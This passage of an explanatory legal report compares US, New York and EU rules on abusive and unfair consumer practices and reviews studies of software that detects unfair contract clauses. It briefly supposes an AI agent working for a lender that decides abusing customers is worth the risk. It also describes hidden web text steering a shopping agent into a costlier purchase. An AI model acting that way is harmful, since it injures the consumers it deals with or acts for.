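The CFPB has had only acting directors during this period. The CFPB's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, took over when Vought's term ended on 1 August (Berry, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*, 2026). Trump has nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive and former deputy director of the CFPB. A Senate committee approved him by 13 to 11 on 17 September (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026). The administration has paused the mass dismissals so Johnson can decide whether to go ahead with them.

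The agency has not given up enforcement altogether. In October 2026 it promised to act against "debanking", banks' allegedly discriminatory refusal to serve certain customers. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that this may be hard to reconcile with the agency's commitment to avoid "novel legal theories". If the agency keeps that commitment, it will probably be reluctant to use the ban on abusive practices in new ways.

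The CFPB has brought only one new case, so an "AI henchman" working for a lender might conclude that abusing customers is now worth the risk. A law-following AI would still have to refuse to abuse them, because the statute has not changed.

### New York extends the ban beyond finance

States can also enforce the federal ban against lenders. The CFPB has withdrawn from joint enforcement with them, so they now have to bring these cases without its help. Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Businesses Beware* that only a few states have their own bans on abusive practices, and that New York's courts are most likely to use California's and Nevada's as models.

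New York joined them on 17 February 2026, when its FAIR Business Practices Act took effect. Until then, its consumer law had banned only deception. The definition of "abusive" in the New York State Senate's bill text closely follows the federal one but applies to any product or service, not only financial ones. The attorney general's examples of unfair or abusive conduct include student loan companies that steer borrowers into the most expensive repayment plans, and health insurers whose lists of doctors include many who don't accept the insurance.

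The legislature amended the law before it took effect. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8811* (2026) narrowed the unfairness test by removing a clause that counted injury to people other than consumers. It did not change the definition of "abusive". It also gives a business ten calendar days, instead of five business days, to explain why the attorney general should not sue. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* concludes that the law still greatly expands the attorney general's powers.

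Only the attorney general can enforce the bans on unfair and abusive practices, but consumers can still sue over deception. A violation can cost a business up to $5,000. If it was wilful, the maximum rises to $15,000 or three times the restitution owed, whichever is greater. A business that is subject to federal law and complies with it has a defence.

If a shop treated customers as the Reynosos' seller did, the attorney general could argue under the new law that an overpriced sale under a contract the buyers cannot read takes unreasonable advantage of their lack of understanding. The buyers themselves could not sue over the abuse under this law, even if the attorney general did not act.

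### Is "abusive" too vague?

Richard Cordray, the CFPB's first director, told Congress that the term "abusive" was "a little bit of a puzzle". Its meaning matters to companies because penalties can reach $1 million a day. An essay in Open Banker compares the word to a Rorschach test, in which people see whatever is on their minds. Some commentators connect it with behavioural economics and others with unconscionability, while others think it merely repeats unfairness. Lawyers have looked to past cases for guidance, as in Mayer Brown's *CFPB and the Use of Abusiveness* (2021), which reviews the standard's first ten years. The Open Banker essay objects that the rules of thumb lawyers draw from these cases usually have little basis in the statute.

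The Bank Policy Institute (2023), which represents large banks, made two main complaints about the 2023 statement. It argued that "abusive" has to mean something worse than unfair or deceptive, and that the CFPB was attacking routine practices that financial markets depend on.

The first complaint is not very convincing. None of the four grounds mentions a higher degree of wickedness, and Congress may add a word to cover a different kind of wrong, not only a worse one. The banks' best argument is that subsection (d) only sets minimum conditions, so a court could require more.

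The complaint about routine practices is stronger. The 2023 statement suggested that people are often unable to protect their interests when they sign a non-negotiable standard contract, and nearly every bank customer signs one. If this ground applies to almost everybody, the outcome depends entirely on whether the bank's advantage was unreasonable. The statement explained "unreasonable" partly by quoting a dictionary definition, "exceeding the bounds of reason or moderation".

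The American statute is more specific than Australia's ban on unconscionable conduct because it focuses on what the customer understood, whether they could protect themselves and whom they trusted. Evidence can establish much of this. A lender can test whether customers understand a fee, and it usually knows from their income whether they are likely to default. An AI agent could make the same checks before recommending a loan.

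Abusive prices are much harder to identify. The statute does not specify how much the only lender in town may charge a borrower who fully understands the terms. German law now sets a figure for most consumer loans, normally twice the market rate, but the CFPB's 2023 statement gave none. JPay was an easier case because the people leaving prison had previously paid nothing.

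## The EU ban on unfair commercial practices and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans unfair trading towards consumers. Like the American ban on abusive financial practices, it mainly protects customers' ability to make their own decisions, but it applies to almost everything consumers buy. Each member state has to turn a directive into national law. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed replacing the 2005 directive with the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would apply directly in every member state.

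The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* also limits what member states may forbid, so it can legalise conduct that a stricter country used to ban. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the directive as a maximum harmonisation instrument, which means that a national parliament generally may not ban a practice that passes the directive's tests. In 2009 the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that Belgium could not keep its general ban on combined offers, in a case about a petrol company that gave away breakdown cover with a tank of fuel. There are exceptions, for instance for financial services, and the UCPD also allows member states to add proportionate rules against misleading or aggressive selling on unsolicited home visits.

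### The blacklist, the two bans and the general clause

A court or consumer authority can start with the directive's blacklist, which names practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The original list had 31 entries, and later laws have added more. For example, a trader may not falsely claim that an offer is about to end, or tell customers that if they don't buy, the seller will be out of a job. The authority only has to prove that the trader used a listed practice.

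A practice that is not on the list may still be misleading or aggressive. It is misleading if false or missing information is likely to cause the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. It is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence is likely to have a similar effect. Undue influence means using a position of power to put pressure on someone.

Neither ban depends on the trader's motives. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised that certain hotels were available only through it on certain dates. The hotels had promised this in their contracts but broke the promise. The agency had been careful and honest, but the CJEU held that a misleading statement is unfair regardless of the trader's diligence. A German court applying section 826 would have found no intentional immoral harm.

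The general clause covers what is left. A practice is unfair if it meets two conditions:

- it is contrary to the requirements of professional diligence;
- it materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer whom it reaches.

Professional diligence is the special skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, in line with honest market practice, good faith in the trader's field, or both. Honesty and good faith bring morality into the definition, which raises the same problem as the German formula about people who think fairly and justly. If nearly every website hides its cancel button, hiding it is market practice but hardly honest. A judge has to decide which common practices are honest, and the directive contains no method for doing so.

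The second condition, that the practice materially distorts behaviour, is more factual. It is met if the practice appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The authority doesn't have to weigh the harm against the benefits of the practice. Nor does it have to show that anyone lost money, as the FTC usually must, so a trader can break the law by tricking people into a deal that is good for them.

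*Deroo-Blanquart v Sony* (2016) shows how the two conditions work together. A Frenchman bought a laptop with Windows already installed and wanted a refund for the software, but Sony offered only to take back the whole computer. The CJEU held that selling a computer only with pre-installed software is not unfair in itself. It noted that many buyers want a machine they can use at once, which is relevant to diligence, and that this buyer had known about the software beforehand, which is relevant to distortion. It left the final decision to the French court.

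### Taste and decency stay with the member states

Recital 7 in the directive's introduction leaves matters of taste and decency to the member states because views on them vary widely. A country may still ban selling in the street for cultural reasons, even if such selling does not limit consumers' freedom of choice.

Germany's unfair competition act of 1909 banned commercial conduct that offended good morals. The Bundesgerichtshof used that clause to ban a Benetton advertisement showing a bare buttock stamped "H.I.V. POSITIVE". The picture may have upset people, but it is unlikely to have misled anyone about the clothes. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned the ban twice, in 2000 and 2003, to protect the freedom of the press. In 2004 Germany replaced the act's reference to good morals with a reference to unfairness.

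So the directive covers the part of morality that concerns people's economic choices, but it has no test for a fair price. The company that sold the Reynosos their freezer might have broken the directive by giving them a contract they could not read. A seller who clearly states a price of three times the market value, to a buyer who understands it, probably would not. The directive leaves that sale to national contract law, since it does not affect the rules on the validity of contracts. A separate EU law on unfair terms covers the contents of standard contracts.

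### How rational is the average consumer?

EU law treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This is a legal standard rather than a statistical average, so a judge can apply it without a survey. If a practice foreseeably affects only a clearly identifiable group of people who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the judge assesses it from the perspective of an average member of that group.

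Critics have long said that the "average consumer" in EU law is too rational. Conventus Law reports that the Dutch consumer authority ACM wants EU law to recognise that people have little time and attention and often rely on mental shortcuts. In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), the CJEU had to decide how far the existing definition allows for these limits.

Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. The Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, thought customers would believe they could not get the loan without the policy. Psychologists call this kind of influence framing, because the presentation of an offer changes how people judge it. The authority wanted the lender to leave seven days between signing the two contracts. When the lender refused, the authority found the practice aggressive and fined it.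 The case reached Italy's highest administrative court, which asked the CJEU whether the definition of the average consumer should reflect research on the limits of human rationality.

In its judgment of 14 November 2024, the CJEU kept the definition but held that a reasonably circumspect person can still have cognitive biases. An authority may take these biases into account, but showing that they exist is not enough. It must show that the practice, in the circumstances of the case, is likely to distort the behaviour of a reasonably well-informed and circumspect person.

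The court also held that offering a loan and an unrelated policy together is not always aggressive, or even unfair. The practice is not on the blacklist, and making two offers at once does not in itself put pressure on anyone. If an authority finds the practice unfair, it may order a reasonable pause between the signatures, unless a measure that restricts the business less would work equally well.

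This is a sensible compromise, because most advertising relies on some bias and a ban on exploiting biases would forbid most of it. But an authority now has to investigate how customers responded to a particular sales pitch, which is demanding because the lender knows much more about that than the authority does.

### What the 2024 Fitness Check found

Websites can combine and test such influences on a much larger scale than a loan officer can. In October 2024 the European Commission published its Fitness Check on digital fairness, which evaluated three consumer directives, including the one on unfair practices, over the years 2017 to 2023. According to the Commission's summary, the directives were still relevant and necessary, but more had to be done about the most harmful practices. One prominent example was dark patterns, designs that push or trick users into choices they would not otherwise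 make.

*Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the directives had only partly achieved their aims. According to the briefing, the Commission attributed this to too little enforcement, legal uncertainty, a growing risk that countries would adopt different rules, and a lack of incentives for traders to aim for high standards.

The Fitness Check estimated that unfair digital practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, a figure repeated in the *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) by BEUC, the umbrella organisation of Europe's consumer groups. The Commission estimated that complying with the directives cost businesses no more than €737 million a year. For the new proposal, it has updated its estimate of consumers' financial losses to €10.3 billion, according to *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative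 online sales tactics* (Kitson, 2026). The impact assessment estimates that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, which is more than the estimated financial losses, presumably because it also includes the value of people's time.

An often-quoted study that the Commission published in 2022 found at least one dark pattern on 97 percent of the most popular websites and apps. This is good evidence that the directive had not eliminated such designs after 17 years, but weaker evidence of lawbreaking, because researchers can count a design as a dark pattern even if it doesn't meet both conditions of the general clause.

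### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

Before the proposal, several groups wanted the Commission to rewrite the general clause. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, suggested adding "digital professional diligence", which a trader would breach by exploiting the advantage it gains from designing the interface and holding the data. BEUC wanted professional diligence to require fairness by design and by default.

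According to its memorandum, the Commission instead carries the substance of the old directive, including the general clause and the blacklist, over into the regulation at the same level of protection. The professional diligence standard therefore remains, and the new digital duties have a separate chapter. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), an article-by-article review of the proposal on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, counts nearly twenty of these duties.

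Article 5(4)(c) makes any breach of the new duties unfair in itself, so an authority doesn't also have to prove a lack of diligence or an effect on the average consumer.

The broadest new duty, in Article 10, would forbid online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording comes from the Digital Services Act, an EU law that applies it only to online platforms, whereas Article 10 would bind every trader with a website or app. Article 10 is also a general standard, but it leaves out professional diligence, so a shop could not defend a manipulative checkout page by arguing that honest competitors use the same design.

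Article 10 also comes with a new section of the blacklist covering ten dark patterns, including fake notifications and needlessly complicated ways to refuse an offer. The Commission could add to this section through delegated acts, which are quicker to make than ordinary legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but would extend it to the whole blacklist, since new tricks also appear in physical shops. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely over how far the Commission may go, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

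Other duties are narrower. Traders would not be allowed to use profiles to personalise prices for people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors or vulnerable, if this is likely to harm them. Games would have to show the real-money price of items priced in a virtual currency. Article 17 would let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling and autoplay.

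The Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for large cross-border infringements. The Act is still a proposal, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, can change the text.

### Misfortune that impairs a person's judgment

The proposal also rewords the test for vulnerable consumers. It replaces mental or physical infirmity with disability, keeps age and credulity, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The Commission took this phrase from the existing rules on aggressive practices.

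Sibony and colleagues see this as recognition that vulnerability can result from a person's circumstances and is not limited to fixed groups. Someone who has just been widowed or lost a job could qualify. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough". Tiredness, loneliness or worry about money can make someone easier to manipulate even when they are not grave, and companies can infer them from people's online behaviour. Some members of the European Parliament reject the division altogether. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, quotes the Danish member Christel Schaldemose, who told a committee that most people can be cheated online and that everyone is at risk.

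The technology industry has the opposite complaint. Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, gives the position of CCIA Europe, a trade association, which calls the new definition vague and fears that companies would have to monitor users for signs of distress. The articles on personalised advertising and pricing partly address this concern by stating that traders need not process extra data to identify minors or vulnerable people. But those articles cover only those two practices, while the reworded test applies to unfair practices in general.

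The test still depends on whether the consumer's judgment is impaired. For Kobelt's customers in Australia, the lack of other credit was a grave circumstance, but it did not obviously impair their judgment, so they might not count as vulnerable consumers under the new wording.

### Shopping agents and chatbots

Several of the new duties concern AI. Consumers would have a right to reach a human customer service representative, and clearer rights when an AI agent buys something for them, as Kitson reports. Lawyers noticed the provisions on agents, and Legal 500 published *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) within a week. Article 17 also lists certain interactions with AI among the features that can encourage excessive use, so the off switch would apply to them. CCIA Europe complains that consumer, data protection and market surveillance authorities would all supervise chatbots and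 agents under different laws.

The general clause is better suited to AI agents that sell than to those that buy. Its application depends on whether a practice distorts a consumer's decision, and the legislators who wrote it in 2005 assumed that a person would be looking at the offer. If hidden text on a website leads a shopping agent to choose the more expensive of two identical flights, the customer never sees the trick. A court could reasonably treat the agent's choice as the customer's own, but the 2005 wording does not settle the point.

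An AI agent working for a seller could follow the blacklist without moral judgment, because whether a countdown is fake is a question of fact. Under the general clause, it would have to predict how a page will affect people. Companies constantly compare versions of a page, so the agent might have better evidence of these effects than a judge does. If moving the insurance option doubled the number of customers who bought it, the agent would still need to know whether they had noticed a useful offer or missed the button for declining it. It could find out with a short survey. It could not run a similar experiment to establish what honest market practice requires.

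### Why ban what is already illegal?

Much of the new blacklist may barely change what the law permits. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks existing consumer law often already prohibits deceptive design. Retailers also consider the existing rules largely adequate. In a statement carried in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three of their associations ask the EU to enforce these rules before adding to them. The law firm A&L Goodbody had raised the question of duplication in its *Digital Fairness Act* before the proposal came out.

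The Commission wants to investigate and fine companies itself in large cases, and it needs a regulation because it can only enforce provisions that apply directly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this reason is more important than the official aim of replacing 27 national versions. But it only explains the change from a directive to a regulation, not the decision to list specific dark patterns, since the Commission could have made the general clause directly applicable without listing any.

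A better reason for the list is that it makes unfairness easier to prove. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that dark patterns spread because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. On Kaplow's analysis, a rule is worth writing in advance if the same conduct recurs often, and the same few tricks appear on thousands of websites. This weakens the retailers' demand for enforcement first, since a specific ban is one way to make enforcement easier. BEUC likewise asks for "clear redlines" in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, but calls the old directive a safety net that is still needed.

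Specific bans can also cover harmless conduct. One of the ten blacklisted patterns is repeatedly asking people to reverse a choice. CCIA Europe warns that this ban could cover reminders to switch on two-step login or to check a security warning. The general clause would probably not cover such a reminder, because sending it is consistent with good faith and does not harm the user. Legislators can write exceptions for security reminders and other harmless cases, but only if they anticipate them.

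For addictive design, the Act adds to existing law by confirming that continuing to use a service is an economic decision. The Commission had already interpreted the directive broadly, but it was doubtful whether it applied when, for example, a person scrolled for three hours without buying anything. Yet for these features the Commission chose the mildest remedy, an off switch. It considered having them off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and users' experience. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended the off switch by saying that many adults like these features, such as the streaks in language apps that count consecutive days of practice.

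The point about streaks is fair, but users could still have switched them on if they were off by default. In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred this solution. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Act for the Greens in Parliament, expects the off switch to become another "stupid cookie banner". Critics quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) accuse the Commission of bowing to "the tech bros".

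Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that a company could now cite its off switch as a legal defence for an endless feed that might already be unlawful under the ban on manipulative interfaces or the general clause. She wants the text to rule out this defence. Otherwise, a specific duty meant to strengthen the general clause could weaken it.

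## EU law on unfair contract terms, and software that detects them

*Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993) covers the content of consumer contracts, whereas the EU's later ban on unfair commercial practices covers how traders get customers to sign them. The directive is aimed at terms that a business writes in advance and consumers can only accept or reject as a whole, such as the small print of a mortgage or the terms of service of an app. Online terms are public and repetitive, so researchers have trained software to search them for unfair clauses. Most of their experiments test something easier than whether a program can apply a standard of good faith.

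### The test, the list and the exempt price

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) reprints Article 3, which contains the test for unfairness. A term is unfair if the trader and the consumer did not negotiate it individually and if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. A term always counts as not negotiated if the trader drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore could not influence it. A trader who claims to have negotiated a standard term must prove it.

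The directive's introduction, as quoted in the *Aziz* judgment, gives a rough idea of good faith. A trader can meet the requirement by dealing fairly and equitably with the other party and taking that party's legitimate interests into account.

An annex lists terms that may be unfair, such as those that exclude liability for physical injury. Unlike the 2005 directive's blacklist, this list is only indicative, according to the CJEU's ruling in *Aziz*, as reported in the blog post *Unfair terms and mortgage enforcement* (2013). Whether a term is on the list therefore doesn't determine whether it is unfair.

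The largest exception concerns price. According to *The Perfect Match?* (2025), courts may not use the test to review the contract's main subject matter or the adequacy of the price if these terms are in plain, intelligible language. This directive, like the 2005 one, therefore leaves a clearly stated but excessive price to national law.

Many apps charge no money but collect personal data, so it can be unclear what the price is. *The Perfect Match?* points out that if data do not count as a price, a court could review the conditions on which an app demands them. If they do count, a clearly worded demand might escape review however much the app collects.

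An unfair term does not bind the consumer. The Irish statute reprinted in Legal Guide's *Unfair Terms Issues* lets consumers rely on such a term, and keeps the rest of the contract in force if it can continue without the term. Under the CJEU's case law, judges generally may not replace an unfair term with a milder one, because traders would then lose little by trying the harsher version first.

Some contracts cannot continue without the unfair term. *Lubreczlik* (C-396/24), decided by the CJEU on 19 June 2025, concerned a Polish loan linked to the Swiss franc. When unfair terms make such a loan void, each side has to return what it received. The CJEU held that the lender may not demand the full sum it lent without taking into account what the borrower has already repaid. Otherwise, a borrower who had repaid most of the loan might have to pay the full sum and claim the earlier instalments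 back separately.

### Mr Aziz's mortgage

In July 2007 Mohamed Aziz, a Moroccan national living in Spain, borrowed €138,000 from the bank Catalunya Caixa and mortgaged his family home. Housing Rights Watch's *Judgment of 14 March 2013, Aziz, C-415/11* reports that he stopped paying in June 2008 and that the bank then began enforcement proceedings. Nobody bid at the auction, so under Spanish law the bank took the home at half its value. Aziz had to leave on 20 January 2011, shortly after he asked a court to annul one of the loan's terms.

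The judge who ordered the sale could not consider whether the terms were unfair. That was left to a different judge, who had no power to stop the eviction. The CJEU held that this breached the directive, because a consumer who wins only after losing his home has little protection.

The CJEU (2013) also explained how to apply the fairness test. To decide whether a term creates a significant imbalance, a judge compares it with the rules national law would apply if the contract did not cover the point. The judge should also consider what legal means the consumer has to stop the trader using unfair terms. To decide whether the imbalance is contrary to good faith, the judge asks whether a trader who deals fairly and equitably could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

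One term in the contract charged 18.75 percent interest on late payments. This interest was not part of the price of the loan, so the court could review the term. The Spanish judge had to compare the rate with the statutory rate and ask whether it was higher than necessary to make borrowers pay on time.

The comparison with national law makes this test more predictable than most of the moral standards in other countries. A legislature has already decided what is fair when the parties have not agreed on a point, and anyone can look up the rule. But these rules differ between member states, so the same clause can create an imbalance in one country and not in another. The good faith question is much harder to predict, because it depends on how a negotiation that never took place would have gone.

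### An £85 parking charge

The judges of the UK Supreme Court disagreed about such an imaginary negotiation in *ParkingEye v Beavis*. Britain was still an EU member at the time, and Addleshaw Goddard's *A reinterpretation of consumer protection law* explains that Britain applied the directive through regulations with almost the same wording. Part 2 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has since replaced those regulations, as Samuels (2015) notes in *Consumer confusion*.

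ParkingEye managed a car park next to some shops, where drivers could park free for two hours. On 15 April 2013 Barry Beavis stayed almost an hour longer, and the company demanded £85. According to a press summary from the UK Supreme Court, he argued that the charge was an unfair term and also a penalty, which the common law does not enforce. He lost at trial and in the Court of Appeal, and the Supreme Court upheld the charge by six to one, with Lord Toulson dissenting.

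Hyde (2015) summarises the majority's reasons. Drivers needed only a watch to avoid the charge. The industry's code gave them a short grace period and a right to appeal. The charge also served a legitimate interest in managing the parking spaces, which benefited the site's owner and other shoppers. The majority concluded that a reasonable motorist would have agreed to these terms. They accepted that ParkingEye could have varied the charge with the length of the overstay, but thought fairness did not require this.

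Lord Toulson disagreed with the majority about the £85 charge. Gowling WLG's *Supreme Court judgment in ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* reports that he thought ParkingEye had failed to show that a reasonable motorist would have agreed to it in individual negotiations on level terms. He also compared the charge with the damages ParkingEye could have claimed for breach of contract or trespass if the term had not existed. Gatehouse Chambers' *Unfair terms after ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* argues that the majority weakened the test from *Aziz*.

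Lord Toulson's reading seems closer to what the CJEU wrote, because a trader needs some reason to assume that consumers would agree. But neither side could prove what a motorist would have agreed to, so the answer depends on which driver the judge imagines. A driver who expects to leave on time might accept any charge for staying late, while one who thinks about queues at the till might ask for an hourly rate.

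The exception for prices makes the result depend even more on how the term is worded. If the sign had clearly offered a third hour of parking for £85, the charge might have counted as a price, which the court could not have reviewed for fairness.

### What CLAUDETTE's labels record

Consumer organisations and authorities can challenge a trader's standard terms without waiting for a customer to sue. But Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018) point out in *CLAUDETTE* that these bodies may lack the resources to do so, and that unfair terms were still common on online platforms. For *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), researchers read and annotated the terms of six generative AI services, focusing on the EU. The AI Accountability Lab reports that the researchers found failures of good faith, transparency and balance, and that several providers had changed their documents by March 2026.

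Lippi and colleagues divide the work of challenging a contract into four steps. A lawyer has to choose the documents, find the suspicious clauses, assess whether they are unfair and prepare the case. They built a program, CLAUDETTE, to automate only the second step, finding suspicious clauses.

They started with 50 contracts from online platforms, containing more than 12,000 sentences. Annotators marked clauses of eight types and graded each clause 1 for clearly fair, 2 for potentially unfair or 3 for clearly unfair. For example, a clause in Dropbox's terms that sent disputes to courts in San Francisco received a 3, because the CJEU had already ruled against clauses that take disputes away from the consumer's home courts. A clause letting the provider change the service always received a 2, because the CJEU had not yet ruled on such clauses.

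The grade of 2 also covered clauses whose fairness depends on the situation. A clause that lets either side end the contract at any time may be fair for a service that stores nothing, but may be unfair if the customer would lose an email address or apps they had paid for. A program that processes one sentence at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

*Memory networks for consumer protection* (2020) extended this work to a larger collection of 21,063 sentences, 11.1 percent of which contained a potentially or clearly unfair clause, and added written reasons why clauses of certain types were unfair. The original collection also became a task called UNFAIR-ToS in LexGLUE, a set of tests for legal software. Many later studies use these labels, but they often merge grades 2 (potentially unfair) and 3 (clearly unfair), so the program only has to decide whether a clause is "unfair". This removes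 the annotators' most important reservation, which was that some clauses are only potentially unfair.

### Recognising a type of clause

*Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection* (Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most thorough comparisons of software that detects unfair clauses. The researchers used 142 English-language contracts labelled under EU law, with a ninth type for clauses that bind users to a privacy policy. They tested seven large language models, which received written instructions and sometimes examples, against eight classifiers trained on labelled sentences, most of which were small language models such as Legal-BERT.

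Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged clauses that really carry the label) with recall (the share of labelled clauses that the program finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. A program that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so it scores badly. The macro-F1 averages the scores for each type of clause, counting rare types as much as common ones. The micro-F1 pools all the decisions, and in this study it is high mainly because most sentences are harmless and easy to classify correctly.

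The best trained classifier, a version of Legal-BERT, reached a micro-F1 of 0.96 and a macro-F1 of 0.78. The best large model, Qwen-32B, reached 0.95 and 0.72. Results for the individual types varied much more:

| Type of clause | Clauses | Labelled unfair | F1, Legal-BERT | F1, Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decides disputes | 218 | 180 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Which country's law applies | 225 | 192 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
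| Limits on the provider's liability | 1,072 | 971 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Arbitration | 165 | 156 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Changes by the provider | 506 | 506 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Termination by the provider | 624 | 624 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Removal of the user's content | 261 | 261 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Consent simply by using the service | 370 | 370 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Consent to the privacy policy | 115 | 115 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

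For the last five types, every clause counts as unfair by definition, so a program only has to recognise the type. Across all nine types, 3,375 of the 3,556 clauses are labelled unfair. A program that recognised the types perfectly and called every clause unfair would be correct for about 95 percent of them without assessing fairness.

The two types with the highest scores include quite a few fair clauses, but the program can pick these out simply by checking whether the clause names the consumer's own courts or law. The software does well on these types because the standard has already become a rule.

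The large models' mistakes also show that much of the task is recognizing what a clause is about. The smaller of these models flagged sentences that just described how arbitration starts. Many models labeled clauses as unfair even though they were unrelated to any of the nine types. The models did better when Panarelli and colleagues first asked what a clause was about and then whether it was unfair. This raised Qwen-32B's macro-F1 from 0.61 to 0.72.

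Two other studies from 2025 also support training on labelled examples. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) got its best overall results by fully retraining small models on CLAUDETTE's data, though GPT-4o and o3-mini had high recall without any examples. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (Tsai, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfavourable financial terms on shopping websites, rather than terms that are unfair under the directive. With a detailed prompt, GPT-4o found 96.6 percent of these terms but also flagged 34.4 percent of the harmless ones. After training on examples, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo found 91.5 percent and flagged only 5.5 percent of the harmless ones.

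Such false alarms matter because unfair clauses are rare. Suppose 8 of a contract's 100 sentences are unfair. At GPT-4o's rates, a program would find nearly all 8 but also flag about 32 harmless sentences. A consumer agency might accept this, since a lawyer would read about 40 sentences instead of 100, but a shopper who sees 40 warnings will probably ignore them all.

### Judging whether a clause is against good faith

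Chilean consumer law allows a better comparison between rules and standards. *Predicting potentially abusive clauses in Chilean terms of services* (Löffler, Martínez Freile and Rey Pizarro, 2025) divides abusive clauses into three groups. "Illegal" clauses contradict a specific legal rule. "Dark" clauses are on a statutory list, and a court presumes them abusive unless the trader proves otherwise. "Gray" clauses are not on the list, and the consumer has to prove that they cause a significant imbalance contrary to good faith, much as under the EU directive.

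In *Retrieval-Augmented Detection of Potentially Abusive Clauses in Chilean Terms of Service*, Löffler, Rey Pizarro and colleagues (2026) doubled the collection to 100 contracts. After dropping very short clauses, they had 8,755, of which 17.5 percent were potentially abusive. They first tested whether programs could pick out each group from all the other clauses. The best macro-F1 fell as the law became more open-ended, from 0.83 for illegal clauses to 0.77 for dark ones and 0.72 for gray ones.

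The order changed when the programs were given a clause's group and only had to name its type. OpenAI's GPT 5.2, given similar labelled clauses as examples, scored 0.55 on illegal clauses and 0.68 on gray ones. The illegal group is harder partly because some of its types are very rare. But the result suggests that software can easily recognise, for example, a clause that makes users pay the provider's legal costs, and is less reliable at deciding whether a clause is objectionable at all.

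For each new clause, the program found the most similar clauses that experts had already labelled and showed them to the language model. This helped a good deal, raising GPT 5.2's average macro-F1 from 0.55 to 0.61. The much smaller Qwen3 14b, which can run on an ordinary laptop, reached 0.60.

Precedents can also mislead the model. One clause in Disney's terms allowed price changes and made customers pay for the provider's errors. The search found no relevant example of either, and Qwen3 14b copied the labels of the irrelevant clauses that the search returned. More often, the model missed a label even though the examples included it. This happened with 27 of the 38 labels it missed for gray clauses.

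Qwen3 14b did worse on gray clauses when it reasoned at length before answering. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.58, and each run took 20 to 26 minutes instead of 1 to 3. Löffler and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may amplify a clause's ambiguity. Results from one small model on a sorting task are weak evidence about how reasoning affects legal judgment in general. Models newer than GPT 5.2 would probably score higher in all these studies.

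A better model would still lack information if it saw only the clause. To apply *Aziz*, it would need the national rules that apply without the term, and some idea of what consumers would accept. To judge the £85 charge, it would need to know about the free two hours, the grace period and the demand for spaces. An AI agent that drafts a car park's terms could have all these facts. It could then compare the terms with national law quite reliably, but it would still have to guess which hypothetical motorist the court had in mind.

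Language models can also misread the more factual part of the test. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* compares how GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5 turned Article 3 into a logical diagram. The diagrams differ on when a term counts as not individually negotiated. In GLM's, either drafting in advance or the rule on the burden of proof is enough, while Kimi's requires both. Kimi's version is hard to reconcile with the text, under which a term always counts as not individually negotiated if the trader drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence it.

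### Do the experts agree?

All these scores measure agreement with human annotators. If the annotators disagree among themselves, a high score shows only that the program has learned the view that prevailed.

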